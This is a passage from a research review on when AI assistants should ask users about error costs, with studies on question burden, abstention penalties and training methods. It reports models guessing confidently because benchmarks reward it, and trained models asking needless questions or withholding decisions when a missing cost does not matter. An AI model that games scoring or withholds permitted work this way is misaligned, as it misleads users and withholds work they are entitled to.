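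In customer service tasks with simulated users, limiting eight models to between one and three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of their success. On average, their score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100 while the burden fell by more than half. The smaller burden is worth the lower score for many purchases, but not for a decision with a lot at stake. A cap also limits questions regardless of how much each one is worth.

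Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, but it left the cost to users slightly higher than setting no limit on questions. That gate measured how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the outcome, so the result is weaker evidence against the value of information than it seems.

Some people don't reply. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), 12 people used an agent that checked in with them about their plans, and they left its last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses a simulated user who answers about two thirds of the questions on average. If a third of cardholders ignored the question about travel and the assistant then left their cards open, the value of asking would fall from 1.5 units to about 1.0.

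Slow replies can also drive people away. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) finds that visitors to a chatbot site were slightly less likely to ask a second question after a slow first exchange. A response that took about 2.7 times as long lowered the chance by 1.8 percentage points, from 23.1%.

People don't always resent questions, however. The users in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) readily answered a health assistant that asked about their symptoms and circumstances. They were more likely to change the subject or end the conversation early with an assistant that just gave answers. The difference from the planning agent may be that these users came with a problem and could see why the questions mattered to it.

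Answering questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant followed those preferences in its recommendation. Some recommendations broke a requirement that the participant could see, such as a delivery deadline. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied, but spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were most likely to miss an error in the part of the decision they had been asked about.

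This makes it risky to rely on questions and corrections together, since a user who has just explained their priorities may assume the assistant got everything else right. The calculation for the card leaves out this risk. An assistant could reduce it by pointing to what the user still needs to check, although Zheng and colleagues didn't test that.

Unrequested advice can also take up the user's time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that experts spend extra time when an AI contradicts them, but that its advice can improve a decision only in those cases. They therefore designed an adviser that gives advice only when the expected improvement outweighs the extra time.

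### When people stop reading

The best evidence on what happens when a system asks too often comes from coding agents, because many of them request permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. A high approval rate is expected because most commands are harmless, but it also means that a typical request is unlikely to change what the agent does.

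Anthropic then tested whether people notice dangerous requests. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers may have been careless from the start because none of their own code was at risk. Neither point easily explains why refusals fell so much as the requests added up.

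Independent studies have found similar results. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their detailed comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Some of the rise could reflect justified trust, but the agents' code hadn't become shorter, so by that measure it was no easier to review.

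*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They still seem to supervise, but by watching for trouble rather than answering routine questions.

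Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided that the assistant interprets the answer correctly. Fatigue can break this condition when an assistant asks about error costs. If tired cardholders tap "freeze" without reading the question, their answers carry no information. An assistant that takes those answers literally freezes every card, losing 3.145 units on average at a 15% chance of fraud, which is slightly worse than leaving every card open without asking. The bank would also have a record of consent from cardholders who hadn't read the question.

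Dong and colleagues' method applies the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is too simple. A fiftieth question probably annoys people more than the first, and its answer is worth less. If an assistant asks about payments with a 5% chance of fraud, where asking saves about 0.04 units, users may stop reading its questions and miss the one about a payment with a 15% chance.

### Asking less often

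An assistant can avoid a question by inferring the answer. From a booking, a location or a remark about being in Lisbon, it can infer that freezing a cardholder's card would harm them. But it may be overconfident. Suppose it is 98% sure that a cardholder is traveling, but only 70% of people with similar data are. It will estimate the value of asking at 0.04 units when the true value is about 0.65, so it will leave the card open without asking.

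Past choices can mislead an agent about how much a user minds errors. A user who has approved every deletion for a month may still mind losing files. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired, overloaded or short of time. An agent that treated those clicks as evidence of their values would overestimate their tolerance for error, and it would become more confident in that estimate as its requests tired them into approving more.

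Storing what users actually said is safer. Zhang and colleagues had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers in the same session. The record kept the user's words separate from facts the agent had looked up, so that the agent would not assume a customer wanted a larger size just because it was in stock. With the same cap on questions, the burden on users fell by a further 13% and success fell by less than a point. Reviewing the questions without such a record did more harm than good.

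Stored answers go out of date. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on users who add to, revise or withdraw a request partway through a task, and a preference stored for months has far more time to change. The card example shows when to ask again. If the stored answer is "at home", the assistant will freeze the card at 15%, which costs a cardholder who has since left home an extra 5.5 units. If asking costs half a unit, it is worth asking again once the chance that the answer is out of date exceeds 0.5/5.5, or 9%. If the stored answer is "traveling", the mistake costs only 2.15 units, so the assistant can wait until that chance exceeds 23%. The two answers therefore need different expiry dates.

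A standing preference settles many decisions at once. Asking about travel isn't worthwhile for one payment with a 5% chance of fraud, but over 100 such payments the same answer would save about 3.5 units, as long as it stayed true. This saving tempts people to give agents too much permission. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules, such as one allowing any Python command, in practice permitted almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue by silently widening what an agent may do.

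Users who choose "Always Allow" may not intend it as a preference. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used it just to get rid of the request, and only three read requests carefully. Participants then used a system that let them grant permission within limits, such as sending email only to addresses at their own company, and asked again whenever an action went beyond those limits. Fifteen preferred this to the usual requests, and one had no preference.

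A preference about errors could have limits of the same kind. A cardholder might ask for a freeze whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 5%, but only for payments made while their phone is in their home country. The AI would then ask the question about travel when the cardholder crosses the border, which is when the answer has probably changed. Writing good limits requires some foresight, and a cardholder who plans for travel may not think of the weekend when their only other card expires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

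## Can a model follow a cost that the user states?

Asking about error costs is useful only if the answer changes what the assistant does. If a traveler explains that a frozen card would leave them stranded, and the assistant still freezes cards at the same probability of fraud as before, the question wasted their time. In the triage tests, models that reasoned before answering mostly followed a stated cost ratio. But most research on stated costs concerns whether to answer a question at all, and models have done much worse at that choice.

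### The option of not answering

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may abstain. C. K. Chow's reject rule, from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, is to withhold an answer whenever the probability that it is right falls below a threshold, which depends on the costs of an error and of a rejection. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If q is the probability of being right, answering earns q − L × (1 − q) on average. This is at least 0 when

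q ≥ L / (1 + L)

If L is 1, the system should therefore answer only when it is at least 50% sure. This threshold rises to 75% if L is 3, 90% if L is 9 and 99% if L is 100.

This is the same threshold as in the card example, with answering as the action. A wrong answer is the false positive and loses L points. Abstaining when the answer would have been right is the false negative and forgoes the 1 point it would have earned. The cost ratio is 1/L, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1/L) = L / (1 + L).

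Researchers describe such systems by their coverage, the share of questions they answer, and their risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener worked out much of the theory of the trade-off between the two in 2010. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks and gave a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the risk below a level the user sets.

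A limit on the error rate differs from a penalty for each error. Suppose a system gives 90 answers that are each 99% likely to be right and 10 that are each 60% likely. It will make 4.9 errors per 100 answers on average, which satisfies a user who accepts a 5% error rate. But a user who gains 1 point per right answer and loses 19 per error benefits only from answers that are more than 95% likely to be right. That user would want the 10 less certain answers withheld, since each loses 7 points on average.

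### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The penalty L for a wrong answer is then zero, so guessing never lowers the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers this way. They argue that optimizing models for such tests rewards confident guessing.

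Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Substituting t/(1 − t) for L in the formula above gives a threshold of exactly t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers and abstains when it should at every target. Testers can check this from its responses without asking it for a probability.

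They also considered penalties that reflect the real harm of an error, but thought this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The objection is fair for a benchmark, where they think even random targets would do, but an assistant helping one person with one decision can ask that person how harmful an error would be.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework called RiskEval to test whether models respond to stated penalties. The researchers gave ten models questions with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The hardest questions were 128 expert-level problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). As the penalty rose, the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence didn't change either, but it shouldn't, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is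 true. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated how each model would have scored if software had applied the rule to its stated confidence. The table gives results for five of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided each score by 1 + L to keep the largest penalties from dominating the average. On this scale, never answering scores 0, and a model that answers everything scores roughly the negative of its error rate.

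| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside rule raised all ten models' scores a lot, but none reached zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher than all of them. The rule can't make up for badly inflated confidence. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 82 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. This fits the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, better than those on HLE. On GPQA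 Diamond, stated confidence was much closer to accuracy, nine of the ten models scored above zero, and the outside rule still improved every score.

In other tests, models have responded somewhat to a stated target, but not enough. A later version of the proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), includes a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose. At targets of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than they would have by never answering.

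### When abstaining has little to do with the penalty

A model that abstains often may be reacting only to the wording of the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 short factual questions. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule and target, while others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

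| Prompt | Target 50% | Target 75% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and the added line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while a stricter target left it unchanged or slightly lowered it. With the line in place, abstention had little room to rise, but Moon found the same lack of response to the target in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions. The models would have abstained about as often for an easygoing user as for a demanding one, so a tester who saw only the 91% abstention rate might wrongly conclude that they were following a demanding user's wishes.

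Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the target. The 12 small models still barely responded to the target. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did apply the target to the supplied probability, but their abstention on their own answers rose by only about 3 points between the 50% and 90% targets.

The choice of questions can also hide a model's failure to follow the stated penalty. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with the right option removed and penalties from 0.5 to 2 points. Abstaining is best at every penalty in that range, so a model could get a perfect score by noticing that the right option is missing and ignoring the penalty.

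### Why triage went better

The models in the triage study were newer, but that can't be the whole explanation for their better results. RiskEval used models from 2025 and Moon's were small, but GPT-5-mini was tested in both RiskEval and the triage study. In triage it responded to the stated costs, yet on HLE it kept answering at penalties of 10 and above.

The tasks differ in what the model has to judge. A patient's message contains much of the evidence about how urgent the case is, and the triage models ranked patients very well. On HLE, a model has to judge whether its own answer to a very hard question is right, and most did this badly. That explains the poor scores, but not why the models barely changed how often they abstained when the penalty changed. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 51%, far below the 99% needed to justify answering at a penalty of 100, yet it rarely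 abstained.

A more likely cause is that abstaining is unusual for a model. "Go to hospital" and "stay at home" are both ordinary advice, whereas "I don't know" earns no credit on most of the tests that developers optimize for. The RiskEval prompt may have made this worse. After the scoring rule, it included an instruction to provide a best answer and a confidence level, which a model could follow without ever abstaining. The triage prompts required only a yes or no.

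Two results that Moon reports suggest that combining the tasks is part of the problem. In an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions, frontier models made better choices when the researchers posed the decision by itself, or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Moon's small models also responded more to the target when the prompt gave them a probability and a scoring rule but no question. But neither RiskEval nor the triage study varied these differences one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes. The practical lesson for developers is to ask for the probability and the decision separately, and to check that the decision changes when the stated cost does.

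### Why the first attempt at training failed

Developers can also try to train the behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each penalty. This works for a company with one fixed penalty, but an assistant with many users would need many models. They argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk.

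Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model to follow any stated confidence target, using a method they called Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a random target between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt in Kalai and colleagues' words, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. The model, which had 4 billion parameters and was trained on mathematics problems, learned to abstain, but did so about equally often whatever the target. It abstained even at a target of 0, where it should always have answered, and was overconfident at the strictest target. Wu and colleagues thought this happened because the random targets made the training signal too noisy.

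*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause. The training used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm that has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The division erases the size of the penalty. For example, if the model gives six wrong answers and abstains twice in a group of eight attempts, the resulting values are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 10.

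| | Target 50% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward in the group | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Reward for abstaining, minus the average | +0.75 | +6.75 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1.73 | +1.73 |

The push toward abstaining is nine times as strong at the stricter target before the division, but equally strong at both targets after it. The difference between targets also disappears in any other group with only two kinds of outcome. For instance, a group of right answers and abstentions pushes the model away from abstaining equally strongly at every target. If all eight attempts have the same outcome, the model learns nothing from the group. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference between targets, and He and colleagues found that these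 were rare and became rarer during training.

### Training that preserves the penalty

RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), the method from He and colleagues, subtracts the average but leaves out the division. A few questions with strict targets can then dominate the training and make it unstable, because the penalty is 9 points at a target of 90% and 99 points at 99%.

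To limit this, they multiply all three rewards by (1 − p)^b, where p is the target. Scaling all the rewards equally does not change the threshold, just as with the costs in the card example. At b = 0 the rewards are unchanged, and at b = 1 no penalty can exceed 1 point. Training starts at b = 0, which gives the model a strong signal about the target. b then rises steadily to 1.

| Target | Right answer, start of training | Wrong answer, start of training | Right answer, end of training | Wrong answer, end of training |
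|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | −9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The researchers trained models on 30,000 questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. Half the training questions were mathematics problems and half were about short passages, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding or with a fixed penalty hardly changed. The RLEC model lost little ability. When forced to answer every question, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be correct.

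When He and colleagues put the division back and kept everything else in RLEC, the model again treated all targets alike, which is good evidence that the division caused the problem. Sampling 16 attempts per question instead of 8 did not fix the older method. Leaving out the division is not enough, though, because a model trained with b fixed at 1 also failed to tell the targets apart. These results are evidence that one small model can serve users with different penalties.

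The model responds to the target but doesn't reliably meet it. An accuracy of 81% is 9 points short of a 90% target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, even the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of its targets by an average of 37 points. Accuracy followed the target much more closely on AIME, a mathematics competition. Higher targets there removed wrong answers much faster than right ones, and accuracy generally met the target even when it changed in steps of one percentage point. A user who asks for 90% confidence may therefore get it on a mathematics problem but get far less on a question about an obscure person.

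The prompt gives the model a confidence target and doesn't mention a penalty, so software would first have to convert a user's "a wrong answer is nine times as bad as no answer" into "90%". A harder problem is that the behavior may not survive a change of wording, since He and colleagues used the same prompt template for training and testing. Moon used a different method, training a model with 7 billion parameters on examples of when to answer at four targets. The model answered 64% of questions at a target of 30%, and 5% at a target of 75%, which it had not seen in training. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt brought the share it answered back up to 93%. RLEC may be less sensitive to wording, but real users phrase things in many ways, and asking for a short reply should not cancel what they said about errors.

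### Reporting confidence and applying the rule outside

The alternative is to train the model to state an accurate probability and leave the user's threshold to ordinary software. Wu and colleagues turned to this after their first method failed. They imagined the model facing every possible target at once, with software withholding the answer whenever the stated confidence p was below the target, and averaged the rewards over all targets. With targets spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected reward is

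2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right, and a user's penalty never has to appear in its prompt.

He and colleagues compared RLEC with a method of this kind, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). They scored both by a measure that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones according to the target. With all questions pooled, the outside rule did slightly better with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC did slightly better with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). Since they trained each model only once, this is close to a tie. The outside rule has the advantages that a developer can inspect it and that no wording in the user's message can override it.

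One weakness of stated confidence is that models prefer round numbers. Suppose a model's highest confidence is 0.9, it gives this figure to 60 answers, and six of them are wrong. It is perfectly calibrated for those answers, but useless to someone who accepts at most 5% errors, because no cut-off separates the better answers in the group from the worse ones. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation), which works as follows:

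1. The model answers a batch of questions several times each and states its confidence in every answer.
2. The program sorts the answers by confidence. For each of several limits on risk, it finds the cut-off that accepts as many answers as possible within the limit.
3. A right answer earns a reward if its confidence is above the cut-off and a penalty if it is below. For a wrong answer, it is the reverse. Both grow with the distance from the cut-off.
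4. Further rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values instead of a few round ones.

After training on mathematics, a model with 7 billion parameters could answer 42.4% of mathematics questions with at most 5% errors, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. Overall accuracy was the same. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the share of questions on other subjects that it could answer within that error limit was 23.6%, up from 12.3%. The gains were less dependable with a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. It could answer only 0.7% of mathematics questions within the limit, and its share on other subjects after the Wikipedia training fell from 7.8% to 5.0%.

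These figures also assume the best possible cut-off, which Rodriguez and Rohrbach found by looking at which test answers were right. A real assistant would have to choose its cut-off from earlier questions. In Moon's tests, an outside threshold worked well at a 50% target when Moon calibrated it on the same kind of question. But at a 75% target, when Moon calibrated it on trivia questions and used it on questions that included many obscure subjects, it let through so many wrong answers that never answering would have scored higher.

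### One penalty for two kinds of error

None of these training methods would be enough for the card example, because each treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose an assistant has to say whether a payment with a 15% chance of fraud is fraudulent. Its best answer is "no", with 85% confidence. If the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 5.7 points, it should answer "no", and the card stays open. If the penalty is higher, it should abstain, and the card still stays open unless somebody else steps in. No penalty, however large, leads it to freeze the card, even though the person at home needs it frozen. A single penalty can't express their cost ratio of 20, which makes a mistaken "no" far worse than a mistaken "yes".

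The reward in RLEC could probably include a separate penalty for each type of error. But the benchmarks in He et al. consist of questions with one right answer, so the direction of an error doesn't matter. A suitable test would need decisions like triage or fraud detection, with a pair of error costs that varies from user to user.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, treat the two errors unequally by using a rule outside the model. They study programs that must allow or block a message, or keep or discard a document, without abstaining. The operator sets a limit on the share of harmful messages among those the program allows, and a statistical test on labeled examples picks the threshold. Simpler ways of choosing the threshold broke the limit in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for the statistical test. A bank could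 set such a limit on fraud among the payments it lets through, and could even set a different limit for each cardholder. But the method minimizes needless freezes only after fraud is within the limit, so a traveler still couldn't specify how many missed frauds one needless freeze is worth.

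## Can a model be trained to notice missing costs and ask for them?

A person who asks an assistant about a suspicious payment rarely says how bad each mistake would be. An assistant that can follow stated costs must therefore also notice when they are missing and ask for them. Some researchers have trained models to notice a missing cost, and others have trained them to ask better questions about facts and preferences. Neither group has yet trained a model to ask about error costs, but their methods could be combined.

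### Noticing the gap

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues used six small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They took ten records from each of 20 public datasets, on events such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and student dropouts, and turned each record into a short description. The model had to estimate how likely the event was and choose whether to act.

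They first asked for the probability alone, five times, and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation, they then gave the same evidence along with the costs. They used five pairs of costs, with decision thresholds from 9% (a missed event is ten times as bad as needless action) to 91% (the reverse), but never included the threshold in the prompt. They framed each pair as eight kinds of choice, such as paying for an intervention, buying insurance, placing a bet, or taking a flat fee instead of a payment that depends on the outcome.

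The untrained models did badly even with both costs stated. When they had to answer without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Adding the costs also shifted their probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence was the same.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the desired answers. Each example repeated the model's own average probability and gave the action that followed from it. If a model put a student's chance of dropping out at 30%, it was trained to keep giving 30% and to act whenever the threshold was 30% or lower, even if the real student had graduated. This can make a model's actions consistent with its forecasts, but it can't correct a poor forecast. The improvement carried over well to five subjects left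 out of training, but less well to new framings. When training left out a whole family of framings, models trained to answer directly still chose the wrong action in 16% to 43% of cases.

A second experiment removed the cost of a false positive, the cost of a false negative or both from half of the cases. An irrelevant sentence of similar length replaced each missing cost, so that the model couldn't detect the omission from the prompt's length. In one case, a missed dropout costs 1,000, but a sentence stating that the intervention takes about 45 minutes replaces the cost of a needless intervention. The model had to state a probability, name any missing costs and make a decision only if it had both costs.

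| System | Correctly said which costs were missing, if any | Also made the right decision when both costs were present |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 11% to 43% | At most 30% |
| Untrained, reasoning first or shown an example | At most 87% | About 70%, larger models only |
| Fine-tuned, answering directly | 85% to 99.7% | 78% to 94% |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning first | 59% to 93% | Lower than answering directly, for every model |
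| Routed pair of fine-tuned models | Same as fine-tuned, answering directly | 88% to 99% for five of the six |

Half of the cases were complete, so a model that always answered that nothing was missing would have scored 50% in the first column. The untrained models scored lower than that when answering directly, so they must have mislabeled some complete cases too. After direct fine-tuning, the smallest Gemma model scored 85% and the other five models scored at least 93%.

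The models that were best at spotting a missing cost were not the best at deciding. On complete cases, they chose an action that contradicted their own probability 12% to 27% of the time. The routed system therefore uses two models. The first checks whether a cost is missing and, if so, names it and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to the second, which was trained only on complete cases and works through the expected costs to decide. The second model's error rate on complete cases was 2% to 18%.

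High scores on this test don't prove that a model understands what information a decision needs. In all eight framings, the sentence that states a cost describes one action as leaving you some amount "worse off" than the other, and none of the replacement sentences use that phrase. A model could label every case correctly by finding those two words and checking which outcome they refer to. Testing on new framings doesn't rule this out, because they contain the phrase too. A real user is more likely to write that a frozen card would be a nightmare, and the experiment doesn't show whether a trained model would count that as a stated cost.

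The trained models also don't ask for the missing cost. They only report that it is missing, and Yamin and colleagues describe teaching models to obtain it as future work.

### When the missing cost doesn't matter

In the training examples, the model may not make any decision when a cost is missing. According to one of the paper's captions, "no action is justified at any belief" in that case. This rule is too strict, because the same action can be best at every plausible value of the missing cost.

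The student in the dropout case has passed none of nine courses. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that the student will drop out. A missed dropout costs 1,000, so intervening is better unless a needless intervention costs more than 1,000 × 0.9/0.1, or 9,000. It seems very unlikely that 45 minutes of support could cost nine times as much as a missed dropout. The supposedly irrelevant sentence is useful because the time is part of what a needless intervention costs. The right answer is to intervene, but the training teaches the model to withhold a decision.

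The same can happen when both costs are missing. The five cost pairs in the experiment have ratios from 1/10 to 10. Anyone whose ratio lies in that range should act if the probability is above 91% and hold back if it is below 9%, so the model needs the costs only when the probability is between those two values.

A model with this habit, once a developer taught it to ask, would ask many needless questions. It would ask how a parent weighs a missed emergency against a wasted trip even when the child has a 60% chance of needing emergency care. The strict rule does give every training example a single right answer, and a model has to notice a missing cost before it can judge whether that cost matters. But a developer could keep the rule for labeling missing costs and change the rule for deciding. The model would name the missing cost, calculate the value at which the two actions break even,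 and withhold a decision only if plausible costs lie on both sides of that value.

Somebody then has to choose the range of plausible costs. If the range is too narrow, the assistant again assumes it knows what its users mind, and if it is very wide, the assistant asks nearly as many questions as it would under the strict rule. Still, a range is a much weaker assumption than a single default, and a developer can publish it.

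### Rewarding what a question leads to

Training a model to ask about missing costs is harder than training it to notice them, because there is usually no single right question for it to copy. Most researchers therefore let the model try questions on a simulated user and reward the ones that work.

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) gave each simulated user a written persona, such as a bistro owner who enjoys art and music. GPT-4 could see the persona and wrote an ideal answer to the user's request. The 7-billion-parameter model being trained couldn't see the persona. It held ten conversations about each request, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers kept the conversation that made the original model most likely to produce the ideal answer, used the kept conversations for training, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the trained model's answers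 beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

Andukuri and colleagues found that a model trained only on the questions became worse at answering, and they warn that such a model may end up always asking. They prevented this by adding the model's own answers to the training conversations. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model made things up, probably because those answers relied on details that the conversation hadn't revealed. Similarly, a model trained on advice tailored to costs the user never mentioned may learn to invent costs.

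Unlike STaR-GATE, which has no penalty for asking questions, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) includes one indirectly. It simulates the next few turns after each reply and scores the resulting conversation. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

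Wu and colleagues also took a version trained on programming tasks and tested it on questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Some of this drop may come from the mark for engagement, which a lively but useless question can earn.

### Paying for the questions themselves

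Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, reward the questions directly. Their benchmark, AskBench, takes an ordinary exam question, removes details that affect the answer, and keeps a checklist of what is missing. A patient's age and medical history might disappear from a question about chest pain, for example. A larger language model plays the user and gives out these points:

| What the model does | Points |
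|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn instead of asking | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of it | +1.0 |
| Gives a right answer on the last turn | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

After training, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 61.5% of the incomplete questions correctly, up from 33.2%. It resolved the whole checklist before 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4%. A second version, trained to correct users' false claims, asked at least one redundant question in 46% of conversations about such claims.

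The trained models also became less likely to answer clear requests directly. On a separate set of instructions, the original model answered every clear one directly, while the two trained versions did so for 62.5% and 50%. These percentages suggest that the test had only eight clear instructions, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but CollabLLM's drop on clear questions supports the same conclusion.

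The scoring helps explain this, because an early answer loses 2 points even if it is right, while a wrong answer on the last turn loses only 1. Like Yamin and colleagues' examples, the scheme assumes that every missing item matters. That is reasonable for exam questions, because the designers removed details on purpose, but a cardholder's missing cost ratio often makes no difference.

Smaller bonuses for asking can fail in other ways. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer service agents on conversations in which some of the user's sentences never arrived. They tried one bonus for any attempt to recover lost information and another only for successful attempts. Neither improved results, and 36% of the bonus for any attempt went to routine questions after the opening message. Telling the agent in its prompt to ask for repeats made it ask five times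 as often after a loss, again with no clear benefit.

Some developers reward a question for how much it reveals. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds such a reward to the one for the final answer. But the user's reply may be informative without affecting the decision, so in *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit a question only with the improvement it brings.

Their program runs two sets of continuations from the same point in a conversation. In one set, the model first asks a particular question, and in the other it continues without that requirement. The user's hidden goal is the same in both. The question's value is the difference between the two sets' average scores, so it is zero if the model would have done equally well without the question.

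During training, this value falls as the model gets better at guessing and rises as it gets better at using answers. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring it, and scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points when they stopped updating their estimates. With a model of 4 billion parameters, CLEAT had a higher average score than any of 13 other methods in all ten settings. The margin was large for travel planning (64% against 50% for the next best) but under a point in two other settings. Choosing which questions to practice by how informative they were helped in four of six settings and hurt in the other two.

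### Learning when to stop

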